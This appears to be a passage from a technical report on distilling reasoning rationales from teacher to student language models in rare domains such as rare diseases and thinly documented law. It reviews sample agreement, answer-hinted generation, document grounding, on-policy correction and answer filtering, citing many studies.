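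These scores show that the models often fail on rare diseases, but not that they fail more as diseases get rarer. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this. It reviews 15 studies and calculates the share of each benchmark's diseases that are ultra-rare, meaning they affect fewer than one person in a million. The accuracy figures are for models without search tools or extra training.

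| Benchmark | Ultra-rare diseases | Correct diagnosis ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Rare Disease List | 1.7% | 64.5% |
| RareBench | 29.3% | 32–46% |
| MAC Medline | 30.1% | 16–20% |
| Phenopacket Store | 52.8% | 20–24% |

Accuracy mostly falls as the ultra-rare share rises, but MAC Medline is an exception. Its ultra-rare share is almost the same as RareBench's, yet its accuracy is only about half as high. MAC Medline consists of single case reports, each on a different disease, whereas parts of RareBench have many cases per disease, so the difference may come from the cases themselves. The comparison, which Nguyen and colleagues added after seeing the data, doesn't separate rarity from difficulty. They could find prevalence figures for only 49 percent of the diseases in the Phenopacket Store.

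Nguyen and colleagues rated every result at high risk of bias, usually because the models might have been trained on the published cases. That would make the models look better than they are. A developer who takes test questions from published cases has the same problem.

One rare-disease distillation study, discussed in the section on how much synthetic data to add, found that its teacher's performance did not depend on case counts. A developer therefore can't assume that a teacher will perform worst on the rarest items.

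In law, it is easier to ask the same question about different places. For *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) took 100 problems from an online legal advice forum, removed anything that revealed the location, and asked three commercial models which law applied in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Two qualified lawyers then looked up the laws the models cited. Error rates differed significantly by place, even though all three are large English-speaking cities whose laws are online. In one answer about Sydney, a model cited a real section of an act as the rule on defendants who fail to appear in court, but that section lets offenders apply to the Supreme Court after a parole or correction order is revoked.

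*LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) reports that, within the United States, LLMs have weaker knowledge of local courts and produce more invented content about less prominent cases. None of this work covers a jurisdiction as thinly documented as Vanuatu, where errors are presumably more frequent.

### Reasoning in other languages

The evidence on languages is more mixed. Hämmerl and colleagues gave 27 reasoning models the same maths problems in every language, which removes most differences in difficulty, and found a persistent performance gap between high-resource and under-represented languages. Asking the models to reason in English, or translating the problem back first, didn't help much.

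Part of that gap may come from the test's settings. Hämmerl and colleagues capped responses at about 2,000 tokens, and Amharic, Hindi and Odia need noticeably more tokens for the same text. A low cap probably hurts performance more in those languages, especially since *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that models rely more on fully written-out reasoning in languages such as Swahili. Models that scored well also tended to be good at following instructions in general, so some of the failures may have been formatting errors.

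Other results show smaller gaps. *mmPISA-bench* (2026) found that leading commercial models could reason in all 43 languages it tested, with high but uneven accuracy. *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* trained models on equal amounts of reasoning in six languages, after which they scored only 1.9 to 3.5 percent lower when reasoning in the user's language than in English. *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* (2025) found that translating cases from English into nine other languages made little difference. GPT-4o put the right disease first in 19.9 percent of the English cases and in 16.9 to 20.6 percent of the translated ones. Its poor knowledge of the diseases was evidently a bigger obstacle than the language, but all nine languages were widely written ones such as French, Japanese and Turkish.

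The differences are much larger when the content is local as well as the language. *ADAGE* (2026) tested analogies based on native proverbs, and accuracy was 93.0 percent in Japanese, 70.1 percent in Arabic and 41.3 percent in Amharic. Each language had its own questions, so some of the spread may reflect differences in difficulty. Still, a developer would learn little about a teacher's knowledge of Ethiopian customs from a translated maths test.

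A teacher's reasoning can also be flawed when its answer is correct. Hämmerl and colleagues cite a study of 65,000 rationales in which the reasoning failed to support the answer at least twice as often in non-Latin scripts as in Latin ones. Testing a teacher in a low-resource language should therefore include reading some of the rationales behind its correct answers.

Giving the teacher the solution doesn't fully solve the problem. Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Teach*, studied a form of distillation in which the student writes the rationale and the teacher corrects it token by token. The teacher has the solution in English. In a Korean example, the student kept writing that a dodecagon has ten sides. The teacher corrected this to twelve the first two times but later accepted ten. Across ten languages, teachers tended to start following the student earlier in the lower-resource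 ones.

### Why agreement between samples is weak evidence

Checking whether a teacher's samples agree takes less work than writing gold answers, but it exposes only random errors. A teacher with a systematic error gives the same wrong answer across samples. The answers below, to two questions about ribose-5-phosphate isomerase deficiency, are invented.

| | Which metabolic pathway does the deficient enzyme belong to? | Which chromosome carries the gene for the enzyme? |
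|---|---|---|
| Gold answer | Pentose phosphate pathway | 2 |
| Eight samples | Glycolysis, all eight times | 2, 7, 2, 11, 2, 17, 5, X |
| Most frequent answer | Glycolysis (wrong) | 2 (right) |
| Agreement | 8 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Accuracy | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

A developer who kept only high-agreement answers would train the student on the false pathway and discard the correct chromosome. Sampling 80 more answers wouldn't correct the pathway. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) likewise argues that when a model's most likely answer is wrong, extra samples make majority voting more likely to choose it.

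Real models make many self-consistent errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines these as errors where fifteen random samples all have the same wrong meaning as the model's default answer. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones or slightly more. A standard detector based on disagreement between samples did well on an 8-billion-parameter model's inconsistent errors, scoring 0.88 on science questions. On self-consistent errors it scored 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

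Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples on hard science and maths questions. Agreement between samples only weakly predicted whether the majority answer was correct, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. When at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on a science question, the majority answer was still wrong 48 percent of the time. The questions were multiple-choice, so a preference for a certain option can produce agreement without any knowledge. The data came from students' coursework, which did not record exact model versions, but a smaller rerun with a recorded version showed the same overconfidence.

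Curran and colleagues found the opposite in their legal test, where answers that recurred more often across ten samples were much less likely to be wrong. This may be because their models had to cite an exact section of a law. A model that doesn't know the section can pick from hundreds of numbers, so its guesses vary. Agreement across samples probably works better as a test for such details than for facts with one tempting wrong answer, as with glycolysis.

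Low agreement is thus a useful warning, but high agreement is no substitute for a gold answer. With gold answers, the samples become more informative, because the developer can look at the wrong ones separately. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measures the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match:

$$C=\sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

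Here $n$ is the number of wrong answers and $n_a$ is how many of them give wrong answer $a$. In the invented example, $C$ is 1 for the pathway and 0 for the chromosome. A high average $C$ among the rare items means the errors there are largely systematic, and the developer should look for better sources instead of drawing more samples. Open-ended questions work best for this, because random wrong guesses on a multiple-choice question with three wrong options already match a third of the time.

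Althoubi used this measure to compare two Qwen3 models, each with reasoning mode on and off. On MATH-500, switching it on raised the chance of a match from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter model, and the chance rose in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks. Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct, from 37 to 14 percent on average. A reasoning model is therefore usually the better teacher, but its errors are more likely to be the kind a student learns.

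Asking a second model may reveal some of these errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B repeated only 9.6 percent of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. But Llama was five times larger, and the questions covered general knowledge and science, so it may have been able to answer them correctly. Ding found that GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, at least for the smaller Claude models. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) examines a similar weakness in panels of judges.

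The developer has to repeat the test for every new teacher. Most of the rare-disease scores above come from models released in 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do much better. But a newer or larger model isn't always better in a given domain. In Ding's data, GPT-4.1 answered the science questions more consistently than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, but its majority answers were right slightly less often, 48 percent of the time against 52. The developer can reuse the gold set if its questions and answers haven't been published where the next teacher could train on them.

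## Generating the rationales: hiding the answer, showing it, or supplying sources

After testing the teacher, the developer has to decide whether to prompt it with the question alone, the question and its gold answer, or the question and documents about the subject. Hiding the answer gives the cleanest rationales, but often too few of them in a rare domain.

If the teacher answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ samples passes an answer filter is $1-(1-p)^n$. With 30 samples, this is 96 percent for $p = 0.1$ but only 3 percent for $p = 0.001$. Extra samples therefore rarely recover a question that the teacher gets systematically wrong. In *HEAL*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) drew 64 samples per problem from a 32-billion-parameter teacher on the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong American school pupils. For about 13 percent of hard problems,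 none of the samples was correct. Losses on rare diseases would probably be much larger, since the best model in Reese and colleagues' test ranked the correct diagnosis first in under a quarter of cases. The filter removes the questions the teacher is least likely to answer correctly, so the remaining data lean towards common diseases.

### STaR and the practice of showing the answer

Developers often fill this gap by showing the teacher the answer. An influential early example is *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), in which GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, learned from its own rationales. The model saw about ten worked examples and wrote rationales for thousands of questions. The researchers kept the rationales that led to correct answers, fine-tuned the original model on them, and used the improved model to write the next round. Progress eventually stopped because questions the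 model always got wrong never produced training data.

Their remedy, which they called rationalization, was to mark the correct answer in the prompt and ask the model again. In one worked example, the question is where you put grapes just before checking out, and the answer marked correct is "grocery cart". Zelikman and colleagues then left the mark out of the training record, as if the model had found the answer unaided. Their full method reached 89.5 percent on addition problems, against 76.3 percent for training on answers alone, and accuracy rose especially quickly with rationalization. On CommonsenseQA, the full method scored 72.5 percent, about the same as a fine-tuned model 30 times larger.

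These were tasks where a hint could help the model retrieve something it had more or less learned. In a rare domain, the hint may supply a conclusion without any reasons for it. If a teacher associates ribose-5-phosphate isomerase deficiency with glycolysis and is given the pentose phosphate pathway as the answer, it has to invent a connection. The answer filter can't catch this, because the teacher can copy the answer from its prompt. The filter also passes a justification of a wrong answer if the gold answer is wrong. In real data, some rare-disease rationales refer to the hint with phrases like "ground truth is X", and answer-hinted rationales made up 4.3 percent of the rationales in the medical audit discussed later.

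### The same 935 problems with and without the answer

Lee and colleagues measured how much worse rationales are as training data when the generator sees the answer. For each maths problem, their generator, Qwen3-8B, wrote two rationales from the question alone and two more from a prompt that included the gold answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They kept the first correct rationale of each kind and used only the 935 problems that had both. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on each set three times with identical settings. The scores below are averages over the three runs, and the gaps between them are calculated from unrounded scores.

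| Test | Answer-blind | Answer-conditioned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 95.4% | 90.5% | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 95.1% | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| Minerva (university science and maths) | 48.7% | 38.5% | 10.2 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7% | 44.4% | 27.2 |

Before this training, Qwen3-8B scored 95.2 percent on MATH-500, so the answer-blind rationales neither helped nor hurt, while the answer-conditioned ones lowered its score substantially. The gap between the two was zero on the easiest of the test's five difficulty levels and about 20 points on the two hardest combined.

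In this main experiment, the model learned from its own rationales. When other models wrote the rationales for Qwen3-8B, the gap was 14.8 points with an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron teacher and 10.2 with a 9-billion-parameter GLM teacher. A 1.7-billion-parameter student that learned from Qwen3-8B lost 6.9 points on average, but its three runs ranged from a loss of 16.8 to a gain of 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek student with more room to improve rose from 79.6 to 89.7 percent with answer-blind rationales, but only to 82.4 percent with answer-conditioned ones. In programming, using answer-conditioned rationales instead of answer-blind ones lowered the score on one benchmark by 9.5 points, even though every program in the training data passed its tests.

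Using only problems that the teacher could solve both with and without the answer isolates the effect of the prompt. But developers usually show the answer because the teacher failed without it, so Lee and colleagues also imitated *STaR* by combining the correct answer-blind rationales with answer-conditioned ones for the failed problems. Qwen3-8B scored 91.2 percent after training on this mixture, 45.8 percent of which was answer-conditioned, and 95.2 percent after training on the answer-blind rationales alone. The DeepSeek student, whose mixture was 27.6 percent answer-conditioned, scored 1.5 points lower with the mixture. Leaving out the failed problems was thus better than adding answer-conditioned rationales for them. This may not hold in a rare domain, where a discarded question can be the only one that mentions a fact.

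### How the hint changes the reasoning

As noted earlier, a teacher that has seen the answer tends to state it near the beginning. Lee and colleagues measure this with the answer-first rate, the share of rationales in which the gold answer first appears within the first fifth of the reasoning:

$$\mathrm{AFR}(C)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\mathbf{1}[\mathrm{pos}(c)<0.2]$$

Here $C$ is a set of rationales, and $\mathrm{pos}(c)$ is the position of the first mention in rationale $c$, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The rate was 26.6 percent for the answer-blind rationales and 47.4 percent for the answer-conditioned ones. The answer-blind rate isn't zero, presumably because a teacher sometimes guesses correctly early or the same number comes up for another reason.

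The students learned to do the same. On MATH-500, where no prompt contained the answer, the student trained on answer-conditioned rationales stated its final answer early, when it could only be a guess, in 48.7 percent of cases, compared with 36.5 percent for the student trained on answer-blind rationales. It also failed to produce any answer within the token limit on 7.4 percent of problems, compared with 0.4 percent for the other student. The answer-conditioned training texts were shorter than the answer-blind ones, yet the student trained on them wrote longer texts in the test. The shorter training texts didn't cause the damage, because a student trained on answer-blind rationales cut to the same length still scored 95.0 percent.

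To find out which rationales did the harm, Lee and colleagues divided the 935 answer-conditioned ones into 438 that stated the answer early and 497 that didn't, and trained a student on each group. The student trained on the early group scored 64.2 percent, and the other scored 86.2. Some problems may lead to early answers whatever the prompt, so the researchers also trained students on the answer-blind rationales for the same two groups of problems. These students scored 94.0 and 94.8 percent. Training on answer-conditioned rationales instead of answer-blind ones was therefore associated with a loss of 29.8 points for the early group and 8.6 for the other. Averaged over three runs, the difference between the two losses was 16.9 points instead of 21.2.

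Most of the harm came from the line in which each early rationale first stated the answer, typically 1.4 percent of the rationale's length. When the researchers deleted that line and retrained the student, its score rose from 64.2 to 88.8 percent. A developer who already has answer-conditioned data can delete these lines with a simple script, though the student still scores about five points lower than with answer-blind training.

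The wording of the request matters more than whether the teacher sees the answer. A derive-first instruction shows the teacher the answer but tells it to solve the problem from scratch and reveal the answer only at the end. This raised the student's score from 78.9 to 90.7 percent. Lee and colleagues say it recovers about two-thirds of the loss, although the fraction calculated from their scores is closer to three-quarters. With two neutral instructions that also let the teacher see the answer, the losses were only 1.3 and 0.7 points.

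These instructions worked on problems the teacher could solve without help, so they only had to stop it from taking a shortcut. A teacher that has never learned which pathway an enzyme belongs to can't derive it from scratch, no matter how the developer words the request.

A developer can estimate the risk before training anything by generating a small sample of rationales with and without the answer and comparing the two answer-first rates. Across eight models, the rise in this rate correlated at 0.96 with the later loss in accuracy. In one DeepSeek model based on Llama, the rate barely changed and accuracy fell by 1.2 points, while in Qwen3-1.7B the rate rose by 26.2 points and accuracy fell by 29.8. Lee and colleagues predicted a loss of 17.4 points for the Nemotron model before training it and observed 17.6. Eight models is a small sample, and all the comparisons used maths.

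### What multiple-choice tests can miss

The damage disappeared when Lee and colleagues gave the same Qwen3-8B students multiple-choice tests of knowledge. On GPQA-Diamond, the answer-blind student scored 37.6 percent and the answer-conditioned student 40.2 percent. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, they scored 54.8 and 54.0 percent, respectively. Neither difference is distinguishable from chance. The researchers attribute this to how little derivation it takes to choose an option.

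This matters for rare domains because many of their tests are multiple-choice. Both students had trained only on maths rationales, so the result suggests that damage from maths data doesn't spread to knowledge questions. It doesn't show whether training on answer-conditioned rationales in medicine or law is safe. A student can also recognise the correct option, or eliminate the others, and still reason badly when it has to produce a diagnosis itself. Developers should therefore ask the student some of the same questions without the options.

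Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing*, trained three student models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on multiple-choice rationales. Two DeepSeek V4 models wrote the rationales for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Students did worse when the teacher was shown the correct option for every question than when it was shown none. Results improved when the teacher was shown the correct option only for questions it had failed.

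The researchers tried two ways of doing this. One replaces each wrong rationale with a new explanation of the correct option. The other keeps the wrong rationale and has the teacher continue it, as if correcting a mistake, until it reaches the correct option. Students trained on the second version averaged 52.5 percent, against 51.6 for those trained on the unfiltered answer-blind rationales. With half as many tokens for reasoning, they scored 52.7 and 52.8 respectively, so the benefit is small at best.

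The comparison also helps to explain why partial use of the answer lowered accuracy in Lee and colleagues' experiment. Lee and colleagues compared it with dropping the failed questions, whereas Goncharov and colleagues compared the corrected rationales with data that still contained the wrong ones. An invented justification of a correct answer may well be better training data than the teacher's own reasoning toward a wrong one, but still worse than dropping the question.

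Adding bare answers gave a larger gain. For every 1,024 rationales, Goncharov and colleagues added 256 records that contained only a question and the letter of the correct option. The average rose to 55.1 percent even when the questions were chosen at random. Bare answers contain no invented reasoning, so they are appealing when a developer has a gold answer but no trustworthy rationale. However, the experiment didn't test them as a substitute for rationales, because its questions had rationales as well.

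### Repairing a failed rationale

HEAL uses the answer more sparingly, at the point where the teacher's own attempt seems to break down. Zhang and colleagues had the teacher try each of 919 older AIME problems 30 times without seeing the answer. If fewer than 15 samples were correct, the teacher made 30 more attempts with the answer visible. Where at most one sample was correct, the researchers took ten wrong rationales and searched the first third of each for the step at which the teacher's uncertainty about its next words rose most sharply. They kept the text before that step, which the teacher had written unaided, and had the teacher continue from there with the answer visible.

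A filter then looks for places where the teacher jumps to the answer. For each step $s_t$ it calculates

$$R_t=\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(s_t)}{-\log P_T(a\mid x, s_1,\dots,s_t)+\epsilon}$$

The numerator is the step's perplexity, which is higher when the teacher assigns the step a lower probability given the text so far. The denominator is the teacher's remaining uncertainty about the gold answer $a$ after that step, plus a small constant to prevent division by zero. The ratio is high when an unexpected step suddenly makes the answer almost certain. The researchers discarded the 20 percent of rationales whose ratios peaked highest and trained the student in three stages, from easy problems to repaired ones.

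A 14-billion-parameter student trained on HEAL's filtered rationales averaged 58.9 percent over five benchmarks, compared with 51.1 percent when trained on answer-blind rationales with the same sampling budget. On AIME 2024, the student scored 54.0 percent with HEAL, 42.1 percent with HEAL but no filter, and 34.2 percent with answer-blind rationales. In a small audit with GPT-5.4 as judge, 8 of 30 repaired rationales contained invalid reasoning or a shortcut before filtering and 3 of 30 did afterwards, compared with 1 of 30 answer-blind ones. However, the judge rated 13 of 30 discarded rationales acceptable, so the filter also removes usable ones.

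Even without the filter, HEAL beat answer-blind training, whereas rescued problems lowered accuracy in the *STaR* imitation. One likely reason for the difference is that Qwen3-8B had almost no room to improve on MATH-500, while HEAL's student started at 19 percent on AIME 2024 and learned from a larger model. HEAL also ordered its training data by difficulty, and removing that order lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 by more than ten points. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because the reported margins of error reflect variation across repeated answers from one trained model, not across repeated training runs.

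Zhang and colleagues warn that repair may fail where the teacher's training data lacked the necessary knowledge. The filter has a related weakness in rare domains. Suppose a rationale correctly states that the deficient enzyme converts ribose-5-phosphate to ribulose-5-phosphate. A teacher unfamiliar with the enzyme would assign this step a low probability, even though the step makes the pentose phosphate pathway a near-certain answer. The ratio would be high, and the filter could discard the fact the student needed.

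### Supplying documents

Documents can supply facts the teacher lacks. In *LAB* (Sudalairaj, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2024), an early large-scale version of this approach, people collected manuals, textbooks and other documents for each subject and wrote a few sample questions and answers. The teacher, Mixtral, then wrote many more from the documents and, in a second pass, checked that each answer was faithful to its source. The researchers designed this procedure for subjects on which the teacher had no training.

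About half of the 1.2 million records in *LAB* were of this kind. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral student scored 64.9 percent on MMLU, against 60.4 for Mistral's own instruction-tuned version. But Sudalairaj and colleagues didn't run the same pipeline without the documents, so their results show only that the complete recipe works. Their benchmarks also covered common subjects, so the case for supplying documents in rare domains still rests mainly on the argument that a teacher can't reason from facts it doesn't have.

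By that argument, the documents should contain the relevant facts but not the answer. For a diagnostic case, the developer could supply a description of the disease's mechanism and symptoms, perhaps with descriptions of similar diseases, but not the patient's diagnosis. The teacher then has to work out the answer from the facts, so the answer filter again tests whether it can. A specialist can also check each step against the passage. If the passage does contain the answer, Lee and colleagues' results suggest asking the teacher to reason from the evidence instead of justifying a conclusion, although they didn't test documents. The developer also has to remove phrases such as "according to the passage" from the rationale, because the student won't have the passage.

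Grounding also has limits. When the same model writes a rationale and judges it against the source, it can misread a passage the same way both times. Suitable documents may be hard to find for a rare disease. Vanuatu's land law is largely unwritten, so someone would first have to interview local experts and record what they say. Even when a rationale is perfectly grounded, the student model must still learn new facts through fine-tuning, which is slow.

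### Correcting text that the student wrote

The methods so far train the student on text written by the teacher. On-policy distillation instead uses the token-by-token correction of the student's own text described in the previous section. Training reduces the difference between the two models' next-token probabilities at every position:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(P_S(\cdot\mid x,\,z_{<t})\,\big\|\,P_T(\cdot\mid x,\,c,\,z_{<t})\big)$$

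Here $z_{<t}$ is what the student has written so far, $c$ is any information that only the teacher sees, such as a solution, and KL is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The student trains on its own writing, including its mistakes, and never copies text that depends on an answer it cannot see. But the method requires access to the teacher's probabilities, which rules out many commercial models. In several recent versions, the teacher is a copy of the student that has seen the solution.

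In the dodecagon example from the previous section, such a teacher came to accept the student's repeated error. Cho and colleagues call this teacher drift. In a Swahili example, the student made a wrong substitution in a recurrence. When the teacher took over after 600 or 700 tokens, it corrected the error and reached the right answer, 78. When it took over after 768 tokens, it continued the faulty derivation and answered 6, as the student had.

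Drift can make correction worse than no training. Before training, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 7.6 percent accuracy on hard maths problems in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili. Two existing forms of teacher correction lowered this to 6.5 and 5.5 percent, though both raised accuracy in high-resource languages. Cho and colleagues therefore stop the correction once the teacher and student assign nearly equal probabilities to the student's text. They also skip the text if the teacher can no longer reach the gold answer from that point. Average accuracy in the three languages rose to 9.0 percent. On average, only the first 7 to 10 percent of each text came before the cutoff.

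Correction also seems most useful where the student is wrong. In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) estimated which next tokens would improve a student's chance of success, then measured how well the teacher's guidance agreed with that estimate, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is none. For a 0.6-billion-parameter student on MMLU, agreement averaged 0.048 on wrong attempts and 0.009 on correct ones. Even the higher figure is low, partly because many of the teacher's preferences concern style. The best teacher and the best extra information varied with the student and the task.

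This kind of training also has a more basic limitation for rare facts. Armandpour and colleagues show that the push on each token's score is proportional to the student's current probability for that token. Suppose the student gives "pentose phosphate" a probability of 0.001 and "glycolysis" 0.999, while a well-informed teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct token pushes its score up by 0.999, as in the earlier calculation, but the formula above pushes it up by only about 0.009. Like the reweighted losses described earlier, this limits how much the student learns from the teacher's improbable false claims, but also from true facts that are new to it.

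Showing the teacher a gold answer does little to solve this. In *One Student, Many Teachers* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter student learned from a teacher that saw the gold answers. The student's accuracy rose from 29.3 to 30.3 percent on science questions and fell from 32.0 to 30.0 percent in biology. The teacher's predictions on the student's text were almost the same as the student's, so the student had little to learn from it. Qwen3-8B, a larger teacher that saw no answers, raised the student's maths score from 16.4 to 85.2 percent but lowered its biology score to 20.0 percent.

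Ma and colleagues got better results by first training a small set of extra input values for the teacher on questions with gold answers. This raised the teacher's score in biology to 58.0 percent. They then distilled from the teacher without showing it any answers. One student trained this way on all four tasks averaged 56.2 percent, up from 21.2 before training. A developer with enough gold answers in a rare domain could try the same, but the teacher can learn only what those answers contain.

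### Choosing a method

| Situation | Suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher reaches the gold answer in at least some samples | Answer-blind generation with more samples | Lucky rationales pass the filter |
| The teacher has the facts but can't complete a hard derivation | Local repair, or a derive-first instruction with the answer visible | The teacher invents a route to the answer |
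| The teacher lacks the facts, but reliable documents exist | Generation from documents that don't state the answer | The teacher misreads the source |
| The teacher lacks the facts and only gold answers exist | Bare answers, or no record at all | The student learns no reasoning |
| The student knows most of the facts but reasons badly, and the teacher's probabilities are available | Correction of the student's own text, with a cutoff for drift | New facts hardly register |

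## Filtering by the final answer: what it removes and what it leaves

An answer filter is usually a short script that finds the final answer in each rationale, converts it to a standard form so that 0.5 and 1/2 count as equal, and compares it with the gold answer. The filter takes little compute and needs no expert, but it can't test answer-conditioned rationales, because the teacher was given the answer before writing them. In several large experiments, students trained on filtered rationales did no better than students trained on all the teacher's rationales.

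Matching final answers is also error-prone. *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), from the OpenThoughts project on public training data, compares two ways of checking the answers in a dataset. The version checked by a language model had 114,000 records, and the version checked by Math-Verify, a rule-based program, had 83,000. Students trained on these versions scored 89.0 and 82.2 percent on MATH-500. The second student's score fell to 55.0 percent when a different program graded its answers, which shows how many correct answers a program can reject because of their format. Some of the 31,000 records missing from the Math-Verify version were probably correct too.

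### How many lucky rationales pass

The filter also keeps lucky rationales, and their share depends on how much the teacher knows. Suppose every question has four options. The teacher knows the answers to a share $p$ of the questions and always gets those right. On the rest it guesses evenly among the options, so a quarter of its guesses match the gold answer. The lucky share of the kept rationales is then

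$$\frac{(1-p)/4}{p+(1-p)/4}=\frac{1-p}{1+3p}$$

Many developers let the teacher retry questions it gets wrong. If they allow up to eight attempts per question and keep one correct response, a teacher that guesses each time will succeed with probability $1-(3/4)^8$, or about 90 percent. This probability replaces the 1/4 in the formula.

| Share of questions the teacher knows | Lucky share, one attempt | Lucky share, up to eight attempts |
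|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.7% | 9.1% |
| 60% | 14.3% | 37.5% |
| 30% | 36.8% | 67.7% |

If a teacher model can solve 300 of 1,000 questions and guesses on the rest, the filter keeps 300 sound rationales and 175 that reached the right answer by luck after one attempt per question. After eight attempts, it keeps the same 300 and about 630 lucky ones. Guesses then make up about 68 percent of the kept rationales, compared with 70 percent without any filter, so the retries almost cancel the filter's effect.

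A developer can avoid this by keeping every correct sample instead of one per question. Each known question then contributes eight rationales and each guessed question two on average, which brings the lucky share back to 36.8 percent. A stricter filter keeps a question only if at least six of the eight samples are correct. A guessed question passes 0.4 percent of the time, and the lucky share falls to about 1 percent. However, this filter also removes hard questions that the teacher solves by sound reasoning in only some of its attempts.

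These figures depend on the assumptions. If the teacher wrongly answers a tenth of the questions it knows, the lucky share after one attempt at $p=0.3$ rises from 36.8 to 39.3 percent. If instead it can always rule out two options and guesses between the others, the share is 53.8 percent. The share is much lower for open-ended questions. If a guess has a one-in-100 chance of being right, as it might when the teacher has to name a disease, the share is 2.3 percent after one attempt and 15 percent after eight.

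The most doubtful assumption for a rare domain is that the guesses are independent. A teacher with a systematic error gives the same answer to a question every time. If that answer is wrong, the filter drops the question, but if it happens to be right, all eight samples pass. If the fixed answer is still right for one question in four, the lucky share stays at 36.8 percent however often the teacher retries, and the six-of-eight rule no longer helps. The real rate may be lower, because exam writers choose wrong options that look plausible.

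For example, suppose a teacher model always wrongly places ribose-5-phosphate isomerase in glycolysis, and the question is which organ a deficiency of this enzyme mainly damages. Its rationale is that the brain runs on glucose, so a fault in glycolysis must harm the brain. "The brain" is the correct answer, so the filter keeps every rationale that contains this error.

### Lucky rationales in mathematics

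Unsound reasoning can also reach the correct answer on maths problems without multiple-choice options, where a guess seldom works. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), four annotators read solutions of this kind and sorted their faults into six kinds.

| Fault | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored precondition | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero, but here x is 2 | 34 |
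| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then declares that n² + n is always even | 21 |
| Miracle step | After confused working, writes the correct x = 1003 with no derivation | 21 |
| Unproven assumption | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that gives the largest area | 18 |
| Error that doesn't affect the answer | Gets x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

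Some of these rationales are much worse training data than others. A student model that learns to skip a check on division will usually still get the right answer, but one that learns the false rule of cancelling digits will get almost every other fraction wrong.

The solutions came from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for a correct final answer. This reward selects solutions much as an answer filter does, although the model was not a distillation teacher. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the model reached the correct answer at least once on 57.9 percent of the 2024 AIME problems, but it produced a sound solution to only 26.7 percent, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose verdicts agreed well with those of human experts. More than half of the problems it answered correctly therefore had no sound solution in any attempt. AIME answers are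 whole numbers from 0 to 999, so even random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts on 64 percent of problems.

Miracle steps seem to have a different cause. Mang and colleagues had the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most probable answers. These included the correct answer for 83 percent of the problems where the model had produced a miracle step, compared with 63 percent of those where its reasoning had other faults. They suspect that the model had memorised many of these answers in pretraining and jumped to them when its derivation failed, though they note that the evidence is only correlational. A teacher could do the same with a published case report if it has memorised the diagnosis but not the clinical reasoning.

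Stronger models also reached correct answers through unsound reasoning, but less often. The researchers picked 32 questions on which all of the small model's correct answers had rested on unsound reasoning. On these, GPT-5 reasoned unsoundly in 4 of its 29 correct answers, and o4-mini in 12 of its 25. These rates come from questions chosen to provoke the fault, and newer models may well do better. All the questions were in mathematics, where a careful reader can find the gap without outside facts. False steps behind correct medical answers are harder to spot, and are discussed in the section on auditing the student.

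### Comparisons of filtered and unfiltered data

Even if many flawed rationales pass, the filter may still be worth using because it removes wrong answers. The largest set of comparisons comes from OpenThoughts, in which Guha and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write 63,200 rationales in each of three subjects, applied a filter, and trained a 7-billion-parameter student on 31,600 of the rationales that passed. The scores below are averages over eight benchmarks in maths, code and science.

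| Rationales used | Maths data | Code data | Science data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 63,200 | 41.9% | 42.2% | 38.3% |
| A random half | 41.6% | 39.8% | 36.5% |
| Those that agree with the majority answer | 41.0% | 41.3% | 35.7% |
| Those that GPT-4o-mini judges correct | 40.0% | 40.7% | 35.6% |
| Best of the other filters | 41.1% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

No filter clearly beat keeping everything. Only one scored higher, by 0.1 points on the code data. It was a simple classifier trained to distinguish DeepSeek-R1's answers from GPT-4o-mini's, so it selected for style more than correctness.

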